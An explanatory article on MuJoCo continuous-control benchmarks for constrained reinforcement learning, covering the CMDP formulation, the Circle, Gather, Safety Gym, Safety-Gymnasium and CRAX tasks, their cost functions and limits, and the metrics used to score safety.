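# MuJoCo continuous-control benchmarks for constrained and safe reinforcement learning

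## Constrained reinforcement learning and why it is tested in MuJoCo

In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour under a set limit. Researchers compare algorithms for this mostly on simulated robots in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how bodies move, collide and slide. The tasks are called "continuous control" because the program sets quantities, such as the torque at a knee, that can take any value within a range. The comparisons are meant to find algorithms that could one day keep physical robots from doing damage.

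### A robot learning to run

A standard example is the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. According to Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the reference page from the organisation that maintains the task, the robot is 75 centimetres tall, weighs 911 grams and has eight motorised joints, two in each leg. The agent is the program that controls it. At each step the agent receives an observation of 105 numbers: 27 describe the position and motion of the torso and joints, and 78 describe the external forces on the body parts. It answers with an action, which consists of eight torques between −1 and 1. The simulator then advances by 0.05 seconds and returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that scores the step:

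reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.5 × (sum of squared torques) − 0.0005 × (sum of squared contact forces)

The robot receives the initial 1 as long as its torso stays between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground. If it runs at 2 metres per second with every torque at half strength, it receives about 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 per step, minus a small penalty for contact forces.

An episode is one attempt at the task. The robot starts upright, apart from a small random disturbance, and the episode ends when the torso leaves the permitted height range or after 1,000 steps (50 seconds of simulated time). The return is the total reward collected in an episode, about 2,000 for a robot that keeps up the pace above.

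A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable parameters, and at the start these are random, so the robot twitches and gets nowhere. Many of the algorithms in this field improve the policy by following a policy gradient. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, with some randomness in the actions so that the robot tries different things. For each action it estimates the advantage, *A*: how much more return followed than the policy usually collects from that state. It then changes the parameters θ a little in the direction

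g = E[ ∇θ log πθ(a|s) · A(s, a) ]

where πθ(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action *a* in state *s*, and E stands for the average over the batch. The effect is to make actions that turned out better than usual more likely, and the others less likely. The old episodes came from the old policy, so the algorithm collects a new batch and repeats the process, often thousands of times. Over many rounds the twitching turns into a gait.

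### Adding a cost and a limit

This reward would do little to stop the Ant from running into a person. It penalizes contact forces, but the Farama Foundation's implementation clips each force at 1 before squaring it, so with 78 force readings the penalty cannot exceed 0.039 per step. Running one metre per second faster adds 25 times that maximum to the reward.

The usual way to state a safety requirement separately is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman treated at length in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process is the mathematical form of the set-up above. It consists of states, actions, a reward, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a distribution of starting states. A CMDP adds a cost, a second number at each step that records unsafe behaviour, and a limit *d*. In the notation that Achiam, Held and colleagues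 (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used, the problem is to find the policy π that achieves

maximum J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here *R* is the reward, *C* is the cost, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. For small problems with a finite number of states and known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. Robots have continuous states, which are too numerous for this method, so the field needs learning algorithms.

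Experimenters usually report the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of safety tasks built on MuJoCo, counts a policy as safe when this episodic cost, averaged over test episodes, stays below 25. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step that the Ant spends in a forbidden area and 0 otherwise. In episodes of 1,000 steps, the robot must then spend less than 2.5 per cent of its time there on average. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy that stays out of the area in 24 episodes and spends 600 steps there in the next one still meets it, with a mean cost of 24.

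*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) mentions stricter definitions that limit the probability that total cost passes a threshold, the mean cost of the worst fraction of outcomes, or the expected cost in each state separately. Tomilin and colleagues note that the limit on expected total cost remains the most common choice in experiments.

### Why a limit and not a fixed penalty

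Instead of using a CMDP, an engineer could subtract the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward. The Ant's reward already treats large torques this way. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced an early suite of safety tasks, explains the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, the car learns to drive recklessly. With a constraint, the engineer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine during training until the car meets that rate.

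Ray and colleagues argue that an engineer who knows the required level of safety cannot compute the matching weight, or check a guess, before training. A weight that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large can prevent the agent from learning anything. They add that even a weight that produces a safe final policy does not limit unsafe behaviour during training.

Achiam and colleagues showed that the usable range of penalty weights can be narrow. In their Ant-Circle task, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle. The region has no walls, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside it. They added to this cost a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon leave the region, then trained policies on reward minus the combined cost multiplied by a fixed weight of 1, 5 or 50.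 The robot maximised its reward and accumulated very large costs at a weight of 1, while at a weight of 5 it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. Their own algorithm, which recalculates the weight at every update, ended close to the cost limit and still earned reward.

The experiment covers a single task, and Achiam and colleagues did not try any weight between 1 and 5, so a workable value may well lie in that range. An engineer could find it by trial and error, but each trial is a complete training run, and on a physical robot every run with too low a weight would be full of violations.

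Newer results support the case for constraints but also show that they can limit reward. Tomilin and colleagues compared two versions of the same policy-gradient algorithm on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. One version used a fixed penalty, and the other used a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight on cost while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it otherwise. At the easiest level, each version stayed within the limit on seven tasks. The fixed-penalty version stayed within it on three tasks at the middle level and two at the hardest, while the Lagrangian version did so on all eight at both levels. However, the Lagrangian version was often too cautious to reach high rewards.

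A more basic objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function. If it omits some kind of harm, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still be dangerous. On this view, constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They also conjectured that costs would carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. The MuJoCo experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because the designers of each task define the cost and the simulator evaluates it without error. They can test the narrower claim that an algorithm will respect a limit once somebody has specified the cost correctly.

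### What MuJoCo computes in one step

MuJoCo describes the state of a robot with two lists of numbers. For the Ant, the first holds 15 positions: three coordinates for the torso, four numbers for its orientation and eight joint angles. The second holds the 14 matching velocities. From these and the eight joint torques, the engine computes the Ant's state 0.01 seconds later.

MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, breaks one such step into 25 stages. The engine begins by calculating from the joint angles where every body part is in space and how the robot's mass resists acceleration at each joint. It then searches for contacts, using quick tests to rule out most pairs of shapes and a detailed test for the rest. After that it adds up the forces that it can calculate directly, such as the motor torques, springs and dampers in the joints, gravity, and the effects of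 rotation. The forces at the contacts are the hard part. They have to hold a foot up against the floor and supply the friction that lets the robot push off, and they depend on all the other forces acting at that moment. The equation of motion ties these quantities together:

M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

*M* is the inertia, *a* the acceleration of the joints, *c* the combined effect of gravity and rotation, τ the motor torques and other applied forces, and *f* the contact forces, which the matrix Jᵀ converts into forces at the joints. MuJoCo finds *f* by solving a convex optimisation problem, which has a single best answer that computers can find quickly. The method treats surfaces as slightly soft, so a foot can sink slightly into the floor. The errors from this approximation become important when a policy is used outside the simulator.

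Once it has the acceleration, the engine moves the robot forward in time. In the simplest scheme, with *h* as the length of the step:

new velocity = old velocity + h × a

new position = old position + h × new velocity

The Ant task repeats this procedure five times with the same torques before the policy chooses its next action, so each action lasts 0.05 seconds.

### How MuJoCo became the common test

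*MuJoCo* (Todorov, Erez and Tassa, 2012), presented at a robotics conference, described the engine as a tool for model-based control, in which a controller uses a model of the physics to decide what to do. The engine was not made for learning by trial and error. Early projects that trained neural networks to make simulated robots walk adopted it in 2015, according to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021). The rllab benchmark tasks followed in 2016, and Achiam and colleagues ran their Ant-Circle experiments in rllab.

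*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced a library that gave many different tasks a common interface. Its robot tasks ran on MuJoCo, and a few were adapted from rllab. The developers also promised to give a task a new version number whenever they changed it, so that researchers would not compare scores from different versions as if they came from the same task. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) described Gym's continuous-control tasks as the field's de facto benchmark. Gym's successor, *Gymnasium* (2024), has eleven MuJoCo tasks, including Ant. When researchers began to build tasks for constrained algorithms, they could reuse robots, software and baseline algorithms that their colleagues already knew.

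*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that MuJoCo was closed-source and required a licence, which is why the open-source project Roboschool provided the same locomotion tasks. In October 2021 the AI company DeepMind bought the engine and made it free to use. In *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics*, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) argued that MuJoCo follows the full equations of motion, whereas engines written for games and films often take shortcuts, such as altering velocities directly, that a learning agent can learn to exploit. They were writing for MuJoCo's new owner, and two of them had created the engine, but their point about exploitation is important for safety tests. If a policy looks safe because of a flaw in the simulated physics, that safety will not carry over to a real machine. In May 2022, Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool announced in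 *Open-sourcing MuJoCo* that the complete source code was public.

The largest change since then has been speed. MJX, a version that appeared in 2023, runs on graphics processors and Google's AI chips and can simulate thousands of robots at once. Its release notes, reproduced on the package-tracking site PyUp, give its speed as millions of steps per second. MJX still lacks some features of the original, including certain kinds of collision, which limits the tasks designers can build with it. A second version, MuJoCo Warp, targets NVIDIA's graphics processors. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA's *MuJoCo Warp (MJWarp)* lists the two companies as joint maintainers, and MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) dates the official release to 12 February 2026. The *Changelog* also lists six releases of the main engine between mid-April and the end of July 2026, the last of them version 3.11.0 on 27 July.

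### Why researchers test safety in a simulator

The most obvious reason to test in MuJoCo is that failures in a simulator harm nobody. An untrained policy sends roughly random torques to the motors. OpenAI gives the example of a factory arm that flails at the start of training and could hit people working nearby. In a simulator, researchers can let the arm flail for as long as training requires, and they can study algorithms that turn out not to work.

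Safety violations are also easier to measure in simulation. The simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a line of code can check at each step whether the robot has entered a forbidden area and count every violation. On a physical robot, researchers must detect violations with cameras or other sensors, which can miss some and report others that never happened.

Researchers can also repeat the conditions of an experiment. According to its documentation, MuJoCo is deterministic, so the same saved state and the same torques always lead to the same next state. This guarantee holds only within one version of the software. Small numerical differences between versions are common, and in a system with contacts they soon grow into large ones, as they would in reality. Two laboratories using different versions can therefore apply identical torques to a robot and have it end up in different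 places. They can instead compare averages over many episodes and several seeds, the numbers that fix the randomness of each training run.

The amount of experience that training requires may be the hardest obstacle to working on real machines. Tomilin and colleagues trained each policy for 500 million steps. Their Ant takes one action every 0.05 seconds, so a physical copy would need

500,000,000 × 0.05 s = 25,000,000 s ≈ 289 days

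of continuous running, without a pause to recharge it, repair it or set it back on its feet. Ten seeds, the number that they normally used, would keep one robot busy for almost eight years. The figure depends on how often a robot acts. By the same calculation their humanoid would need 87 days per run, and their simplest robot, a sphere that moves over a flat surface, 46 days. For a two-jointed arm that acts every 0.02 seconds, 500 million steps come to 116 days of movement, and Tomilin and colleagues completed such a run in 13 minutes on a single graphics processor.

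Smaller experiments need less training. When the same team checked its Ant against an older benchmark, it trained the agent for only 2 million steps, or about 28 hours of movement. A laboratory could run a robot for that long if the robot survived the falls, but it could hardly do so for every algorithm, task and seed in a full comparison.

Although violations during training in a simulator do no damage, Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that benchmarks should count the cost incurred throughout training as well as the cost of the finished policy. They acknowledged that most of reinforcement learning's successes up to then had relied on simulators. But they expected that for many problems, especially those involving people or very complex systems, nobody would be able to build an accurate enough simulator. They thought methods for transferring policies from simulation to reality might help,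 but that developers would increasingly have to train agents directly in the real world, where the agents would make their early mistakes around people and equipment.

Much robot training has so far stayed in simulation. Tomilin and colleagues describe large-scale training on simulators that run on graphics processors, followed "in some cases" by transfer to physical robots, though this brief remark doesn't show how common either practice is. When developers train in simulation and then transfer the policy, only violations that occur when the finished policy runs on a physical robot can hurt someone.

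## How the tasks are built

Since 2017, research groups building tasks for constrained reinforcement learning have borrowed robots and rules from one another, often keeping a task's name while changing its numerical settings. Two papers can therefore report "Ant-Circle" scores from different versions of the task.

### Circle and Gather

Achiam and colleagues designed two tasks for their 2017 experiments. In Circle, which includes the Ant-Circle task described earlier, the robot runs counter-clockwise, and the safe region is a narrow strip through the circle's centre. At each step the robot receives

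reward = (x · v_y − y · v_x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − r|)

cost = 1 if |x| > x_lim, otherwise 0

Here *x* and *y* are the robot's coordinates relative to the centre of the circle, v_x and v_y are the corresponding velocities, and *r* is the circle's radius. Achiam and colleagues write the radius as *d*, the letter they also use for the cost limit. For the point robot, a simple mass that moves over a flat surface, *r* is 15 and x_lim is 2.5. The values are 10 and 3 for the Ant, and 10 and 2.5 for a simple humanoid.

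The numerator measures how fast the robot moves around the centre, and equals ρ × *s* when the robot follows a circle of radius ρ at speed *s*. The denominator is 1 on the target circle and grows with distance from it. A policy that maximises reward therefore stays on the target circle. At a given speed, the point robot earns 15*s* per step there, compared with 7*s* one unit inside it (14*s* divided by 2) and 8*s* one unit outside it (16*s* divided by 2).

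Most of that path is unsafe. The circle is 30 units across and the strip is 5 units wide, so they overlap only near the top and bottom of the circle. Each of the two safe arcs spans 2 × arcsin(2.5/15), or about 19 degrees. Together they make up 11 per cent of the circle, and a robot that runs full laps incurs cost on the other 89 per cent. For the Ant, the unsafe share is 81 per cent.

The best safe path runs straight along the edges of the strip, where the reward is much lower. Halfway along an edge, the point robot is 12.5 units from the target circle and, at speed s, earns 2.5s / 13.5, or about 0.19s, per step.

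Because these edges have no walls, the policy can get more reward by spending some steps outside the strip, as long as it stays within the cost limit. Achiam and colleagues set this limit at 5 for the point robot (50 to 65 steps per episode) and at 10 for the Ant (500 steps) and the humanoid (1,000 steps).

Later papers kept the geometry and changed the limits. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) used a limit of 7 for the point robot. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) rebuilt the Ant and humanoid versions in OpenAI Gym with a limit of 50, five times the original.

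In Gather, the robot collects apples and has to avoid bombs. The point robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple and a cost of 1 for each bomb. Its episodes last 15 steps, with two apples and eight bombs on the map. The Ant's episodes have eight apples and eight bombs and last 500 steps unless it falls over, which ends the episode and deducts 10 from its reward. The cost in Gather rises once for each bomb the robot hits, while the cost in Circle keeps rising for as long as the robot stays outside the strip.

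Achiam and colleagues set the limit in Gather at 0.1 for the point robot, or one bomb in every ten episodes, and at 0.2 for the Ant. They discounted later costs by a factor of 0.995 per step. The discount has little effect over the point robot's 15 steps, but a bomb the Ant collects at the end of 500 steps counts for only 8 per cent as much as one it collects at the start.

Chow and colleagues used the point robot's version, but subtracted 10 from the reward for each bomb collected and set the limit at 2 or 4, depending on the algorithm. Their robot could therefore collect several bombs per episode and still count as safe. The reward penalty also discourages collecting bombs even without the constraint, which makes the task a weaker test of whether an algorithm enforces the constraint.

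### Safety Gym

The geometry of Circle is the same in every episode. Ray and colleagues worried that an agent could solve such tasks by memorising one sequence of movements, which would be little evidence of its safety in unfamiliar surroundings. Their 2019 suite, Safety Gym, therefore rearranges the scene at random at the start of each episode.

The suite has three robots:

- Point moves on a plane. One motor turns it and another drives it forwards or backwards. A small square on its front helps it push boxes.
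- Car has two separately driven wheels and a free-rolling wheel at the back. The policy has to coordinate both motors to turn or to drive straight.
- Doggo has four legs, each with two motors at the hip and one at the knee. Its designers intended that even random actions should keep it upright and move it around a little.

Each robot can perform three tasks. In Goal, it drives or walks into a marked circle, and a new circle appears elsewhere. In Button, it touches the highlighted one of several buttons, and then another lights up. In Push, it moves a box into a marked circle. A robot can complete a task several times in one episode, while the obstacles stay in place.

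The benchmark tasks pay a reward for each completion and a smaller one for progress towards it. For Goal, the simplest form of such a reward is

reward = (distance to goal before the step − distance after the step) + a fixed bonus on arrival

The progress reward is negative when the robot moves away from the goal, so the robot gains nothing by moving back and forth. Button uses the same form of reward, based on the distance to the highlighted button. In Push, the progress reward has two terms, one for bringing the robot closer to the box and one for bringing the box closer to the goal. Without these progress rewards, the robot would receive no reward until it completed the task by chance.

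Five kinds of object can produce cost. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter. Like the edges in Circle, they have no physical effect. Vases are small, fragile blocks that the robot should not touch or move. Pillars are rigid, fixed obstacles. Gremlins are quickly moving objects that the robot has to avoid. In the Button task, pressing a wrong button also produces cost.

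Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has no unsafe objects and lets researchers check that an agent can learn the task itself. The other two levels contain these sources of cost:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards | More hazards, and vases |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
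| Push | Hazards | More hazards, and pillars |

Level 1 of Goal also contains one vase, and level 1 of Push one pillar, but the robot can hit either without incurring a cost. In this field, an environment is one combination of robot, task and level, so three robots, three tasks and two levels with costs make 18 constrained environments.

By default, each kind of object produces a cost of 1 in any step when the robot interacts with it unsafely, and 0 otherwise. The software reports these costs separately and can also combine them. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used a combined cost of 1 for any step with at least one unsafe interaction, so a robot that touches a vase while standing in a hazard incurs a cost of 1, not 2.

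Safety Gym has no built-in cost limit, because Ray and colleagues regarded the limit as a choice for the system's designer. In their experiments, they set the limit *d* to 25 for every environment, with episodes of 1,000 steps. This value has since become the usual default.

### What a cost of 0 or 1 leaves out

A 0/1 cost is easy to define and add up, but it measures only how long a robot is unsafe, not how badly. A Car that brushes against a vase for one step incurs the same cost as one that hits it at full speed for one step. Moving faster can even reduce the total cost, since a robot that crosses a hazard in 5 steps incurs 5, while one that takes 20 steps incurs 20. This makes sense if the hazard represents a patch of radiation, where exposure grows with time, but less sense if it represents a place where people walk.

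A graded cost can express how severe an unsafe event is. For a navigation robot, Chow and colleagues used a cost that accounts for the robot's speed in a collision and limited the total impact energy, so the robot could touch a wall but had to avoid ramming it. But the designer must decide how much worse a fast collision is than a slow one, whereas a 0/1 cost only requires deciding which events are unsafe.

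### Pseudo-lidar and the other observations

To avoid obstacles, a policy needs to know where they are. A physical robot might use lidar, a sensor that sends out laser beams and measures the distance to whatever surface each beam hits. Safety Gym can imitate this by tracing rays through the MuJoCo scene, but by default it uses pseudo-lidar, a calculation based on the objects' known positions. It works as follows:

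1. The program divides the directions around the robot into sectors, called bins.
2. It takes one kind of object, such as hazards, and works out the direction and distance of each one from the robot.
3. It writes a number into the bin for that direction, with a higher number for a closer object.
4. It repeats the procedure with a fresh set of bins for each other kind of object.

If the robot has a hazard just ahead of it and a vase farther away behind it, the hazard channel contains a high number in a front bin and the vase channel contains a lower number in a rear bin. The policy receives both channels as lists of numbers.

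Ray and colleagues preferred pseudo-lidar to ray tracing because it behaves better for some kinds of object. It also makes perception far easier than it is on a physical robot. Each kind of object has its own channel, so the policy never has to tell a fragile vase from a rigid pillar. The calculation ignores lines of sight, so a pillar does not hide the objects behind it. The policy can also detect hazards, which are flat circles on the ground that a laser beam would miss. An algorithm that does well with pseudo-lidar has learned to act safely on nearly perfect information about its surroundings, which a physical robot would first have to obtain from its sensors.

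The remaining observations describe the robot itself. The Point robot has 12 such numbers, three each from an accelerometer, a velocity sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. Observations for robots with joints can also include the joints' positions and velocities. The designers encoded each angle by its sine and cosine, which avoids a sudden jump from 360 degrees to 0 after a full turn.

### Speed limits

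Velocity tasks need no obstacles. They take the walking and swimming robots of OpenAI Gym, which earn reward for moving forward, and add a cost for moving too fast. Chow and colleagues built an early example in 2019 with the HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot:

cost = 1 if |v| > 1, otherwise 0

Episodes lasted 200 steps and the cost limit was 50, so the robot could break the speed limit for a quarter of the time.

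Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to six robots in 2020, but with a different cost. They used the speed itself:

cost = √(v_x² + v_y²) for robots that move on a plane

cost = |v_x| for robots that move along a line

The cost limit for each robot is half the cost reached by an agent trained for a million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that ignores cost. This makes the limit binding, meaning that a policy trained for reward alone would exceed it. Further experiments used limits of 25 and 75 per cent of the unconstrained agent's cost.

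The resulting limits were 103.12 for the Ant, 151.99 for the HalfCheetah and between 20 and 83 for the other four robots. These figures are discounted sums. Zhang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the weights on the 1,000 steps of an episode add up to about 100. The Ant's limit therefore corresponds to an average speed of about 1 metre per second. The first 100 steps account for 63 per cent of the total weight, so a robot that starts slowly can run much faster later and still meet the limit.

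The velocity tasks in common use today come from Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a suite that also contains an updated version of Safety Gym. They combine a 0/1 cost, like that of Chow and colleagues, with a separate speed limit for each robot:

cost = 1 if √(v_x² + v_y²) > v_limit, otherwise 0

For the Ant, v_limit is 2.62 metres per second. Under the usual cost limit of 25, it can exceed this speed for an average of 25 steps per full episode of 1,000 steps.

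Ji and colleagues describe the cost as the speed itself, as in the tasks of Zhang and colleagues, but their results fit the 0/1 formula. Their unconstrained Ant had an average return of about 5,900 and an average episodic cost of 944. The Ant's reward per step is at most 1 plus its forward speed, so a return of 5,900 over 1,000 steps requires an average speed of at least 4.9 metres per second. If the cost were the speed, the episodic cost would be at least 4,900. A cost of 944 is consistent with a count of the steps above the speed limit.

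By the same calculation, the speed limit of 2.62 is about half the unconstrained agent's speed. It is also more than twice the average speed that Zhang and colleagues allowed their Ant. When a limit is derived from a trained agent, longer or better training makes the limit more permissive. The limit is unrelated to the speed at which a real robot of this size would become dangerous.

The two kinds of cost also lead to different behaviour. When the cost is the speed itself, a robot can sprint for part of the episode and make up for it by walking slowly afterwards. When the cost is 0 or 1, running at a steady 2.61 metres per second incurs no cost, while a steady 2.63 incurs a cost of 1,000 per episode, as much as running at twice that speed. The best policy is then to run just below the limit all the time. For the Ant, this yields at most about 1 + 2.62 = 3.62 points per step, or roughly 3,600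 per episode, plus the little it can gain in the 25 steps in which it may exceed the limit.

Velocity tasks are simpler than navigation tasks. Reward and cost depend on the same quantity, the agent has no obstacles to detect or avoid, and the correct behaviour is the same in every episode. In navigation tasks such as Goal and Push, the policy has to find a new safe route each episode, and the most direct route is sometimes blocked.

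### Repairs and additions in Safety-Gymnasium

By 2023 Safety Gym had become hard to use. It relied on mujoco-py, a Python interface to MuJoCo that its developers had stopped supporting after 2021, and installation required particular compiler versions. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite to call MuJoCo directly, so researchers can install it with a single command and use newer versions of the engine. They report that the rebuilt suite renders images twice as fast on a CPU.

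Ji and colleagues also adjusted the parameters of the physical models for two robots, Point and Car, to reduce their tendency to oscillate excessively while running. As a result, Point and Car in Safety-Gymnasium do not move exactly like the robots of the same names in Safety Gym, and comparisons between new scores and those from 2019 involve slightly different robots.

The new suite adds two robots for navigation, an Ant and a Racecar, and brings back Circle as a full benchmark task. It has 40 navigation environments, one for each combination of five robots, four tasks (Goal, Button, Push and Circle) and two difficulty levels. Ji and colleagues also added six single-agent velocity tasks, which use the Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Swimmer and Walker2d. Another eight velocity tasks divide one robot's body among several agents, so that, for example, two agents each control half of the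 Ant's joints. All 54 environments in their experiments used a cost limit of 25.

Vision-only tasks, added to address a gap in the original design, replace pseudo-lidar with camera images, either in colour alone or with a depth value for each pixel. The policy then has to recognise obstacles from the images, and objects can block one another from view, as they would on a physical robot.

Another group of tasks, in which a pair of robotic hands throw and catch a ball, runs in Isaac Gym, a different simulator that uses graphics processors. Their costs depend on the robot's posture. In Safety Joint, one joint of the forefinger can physically turn 20 degrees either way, and the cost is 1 whenever it turns more than 10. Such a cost could represent a limit that protects a motor or tendon from wear. Safety Finger also restricts two more joints of the same finger to the middle half of their range,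 and its cost is 1 if any of the three is outside its permitted range.

### CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues released CRAX in June 2026. It adds tasks named Height, Pathway, Lift and Reach and has eight robot bodies. Policies can receive camera views, and the simulation runs on graphics processors.

The faster simulation lets researchers train agents for more steps. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, while the CRAX experiments ran for 500 million. An algorithm that fails after 10 million steps may have needed more experience, but this explanation is less likely after longer training.

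### The suites compared

The table lists the main designs and the limits their creators used. The limits are not directly comparable because episode lengths differ and some of the sums are discounted.

| Suite or task | What the robot does | Robots | Cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (2017) | Runs around a circle | Point, Ant, Humanoid | 1 per step outside the strip | 5 for Point, 10 for the others |
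| Gather (2017) | Collects apples | Point, Ant | 1 per bomb | 0.1 for Point, 0.2 for Ant |
| HalfCheetah-Safe (2019) | Runs forward | HalfCheetah | 1 per step above a speed of 1 | 50 |
| Safety Gym (2019) | Goal, Button, Push | Point, Car, Doggo | 1 per step with any unsafe interaction | None built in; 25 in experiments |
| Speed-limit tasks (2020) | Moves forward | Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Swimmer, Walker2d | The speed at each step | Half the cost of an unconstrained agent |
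| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation (2023) | Goal, Button, Push, Circle | Point, Car, Doggo, Racecar, Ant | Based on unsafe contacts and forbidden areas | 25 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity (2023) | Moves forward | The same six as in the 2020 tasks | 1 per step above the robot's speed limit | 25 |
| CRAX (2026) | Includes Height, Pathway, Lift and Reach | Eight bodies | Added up over the episode | 25 |

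## What the scores measure

A training run on one of these tasks produces millions of rewards and costs, which researchers must reduce to a few metrics before they can compare algorithms. Later benchmarks mostly use the metrics that Ray and colleagues chose for Safety Gym in 2019.

### The Safety Gym protocol

Ray and colleagues measured three quantities for each training run:

average return: J_r = E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ]

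average episodic cost: J_c = E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ]

cost rate: ρ_c = total cost during training / number of training steps

The scores are undiscounted sums over an episode, so an unsafe step counts the same at the end as at the start. A policy is safe if its cost score J_c is no higher than the limit d.

With the usual cost limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a policy that spends 25 steps of every episode in a hazard meets the limit. So does a policy that avoids hazards for nine episodes and then spends 250 steps of the tenth in one, because its average episodic cost is also 25.

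If a robot behaved in either way throughout training, its cost rate would be 25 / 1,000 = 0.025. Ray and colleagues treated a training run with this rate as meeting the limit on average. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, so a run at this rate would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" ranks every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. With a limit of 25, a robot that reaches dozens of goals at an average cost of 26 ranks below one that stands still in a safe spot. Between two safe agents with equal amounts of training, one dominates the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and does at least as well on the other measure. If each is better on one measure, the rule leaves them unranked.

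Returns and costs differ in scale from task to task. Before averaging over tasks, Ray and colleagues therefore compared each result with that of PPO, which ignores cost:

normalised return = J_r / J_r(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ_c / ρ_c(PPO)

Suppose the cost limit is 25, and PPO ends training with an average cost of 65 and another algorithm with 35. The second algorithm's normalised violation is (35 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 0.25. Any algorithm within the limit scores 0, so staying far below the limit on one task cannot offset a violation on another. Averaging can still make a serious failure look small. An algorithm that meets the limit in 17 of the 18 environments but is as unsafe as PPO in the last has an average violation of only 0.056. The target is zero, or close enough to zero that noise could explain the difference.

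The constant ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero. If PPO meets the limit, ε becomes the denominator, and a one-unit overshoot counts as a million. The formula therefore makes sense only on tasks where PPO exceeds the limit. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO stayed within the limit on two of their eight easiest tasks.

### During training or afterwards

The average episodic cost at the end of training measures the safety of the final policy. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training, so it matters most for robots that learn on real hardware.

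Papers usually report the safety of the finished policy. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, observed that many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the return and cost of the policy after training. Tomilin and colleagues also scored the final policy in their main results, over 128 test episodes, and put violations during training in an appendix. The appendix shows that, on a task in which a humanoid must keep to a speed limit, all four constrained algorithms they examined ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training.

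Ray and colleagues conceded that the cost rate has a weakness of its own. A run whose cost swings up and down can have the same cost rate as a stable one. A very long run can also dilute a dangerous start. Tomilin and colleagues proposed a measure that deals with the swings, called cumulative violation:

cumulative violation = (1 / (d × (T₁ − T₀))) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

Here C(t) is the policy's episodic cost after *t* training steps, and the integral covers all of training, from T₀ to T₁. The result is the average overshoot as a fraction of the limit. If one run stays at a cost of 25 and another spends half its time at 0 and half at 50, both have a cost rate of 0.025, but their cumulative violations are 0 and 0.5, respectively.

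This measure ignores all cost below the limit. A run whose cost stays at 24 scores 0, the same as a run with no cost, although it contains 240,000 unsafe steps in every 10 million. Ray and colleagues had rejected measures of this kind for that reason in 2019, arguing that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk. The two measures quantify different things, and researchers can compute both from the same training log.

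Neither measure separates the steady policy from the erratic one, because both start from averages over episodes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses two measures that look at training episodes one by one:

violation rate = episodes with cost above d / all training episodes

violation magnitude = average of (episodic cost − d) over the violating episodes

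The steady policy has a violation rate of 0, while the erratic policy has a rate of 0.1 and a magnitude of 225. Both numbers are needed because frequent violations can be small. For example, a policy whose episodes alternate between costs of 20 and 30 has a violation rate of 0.5 but a magnitude of only 5.

### How severe and how long

When the cost is 0 or 1, none of the measures so far distinguishes a light touch from a violent collision. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot controllers that follow natural-language instructions, gives the example of a 200-newton limit on contact force, under which forces of 201 and 500 newtons each count as one violation. Its Violation Severity Index divides the amount over the limit by a scale fixed for that rule, caps the result at 1 and keeps the highest value in each episode. Safe episodes score 0, so the average over all episodes equals the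 probability of an unsafe episode multiplied by the mean severity of the unsafe ones.

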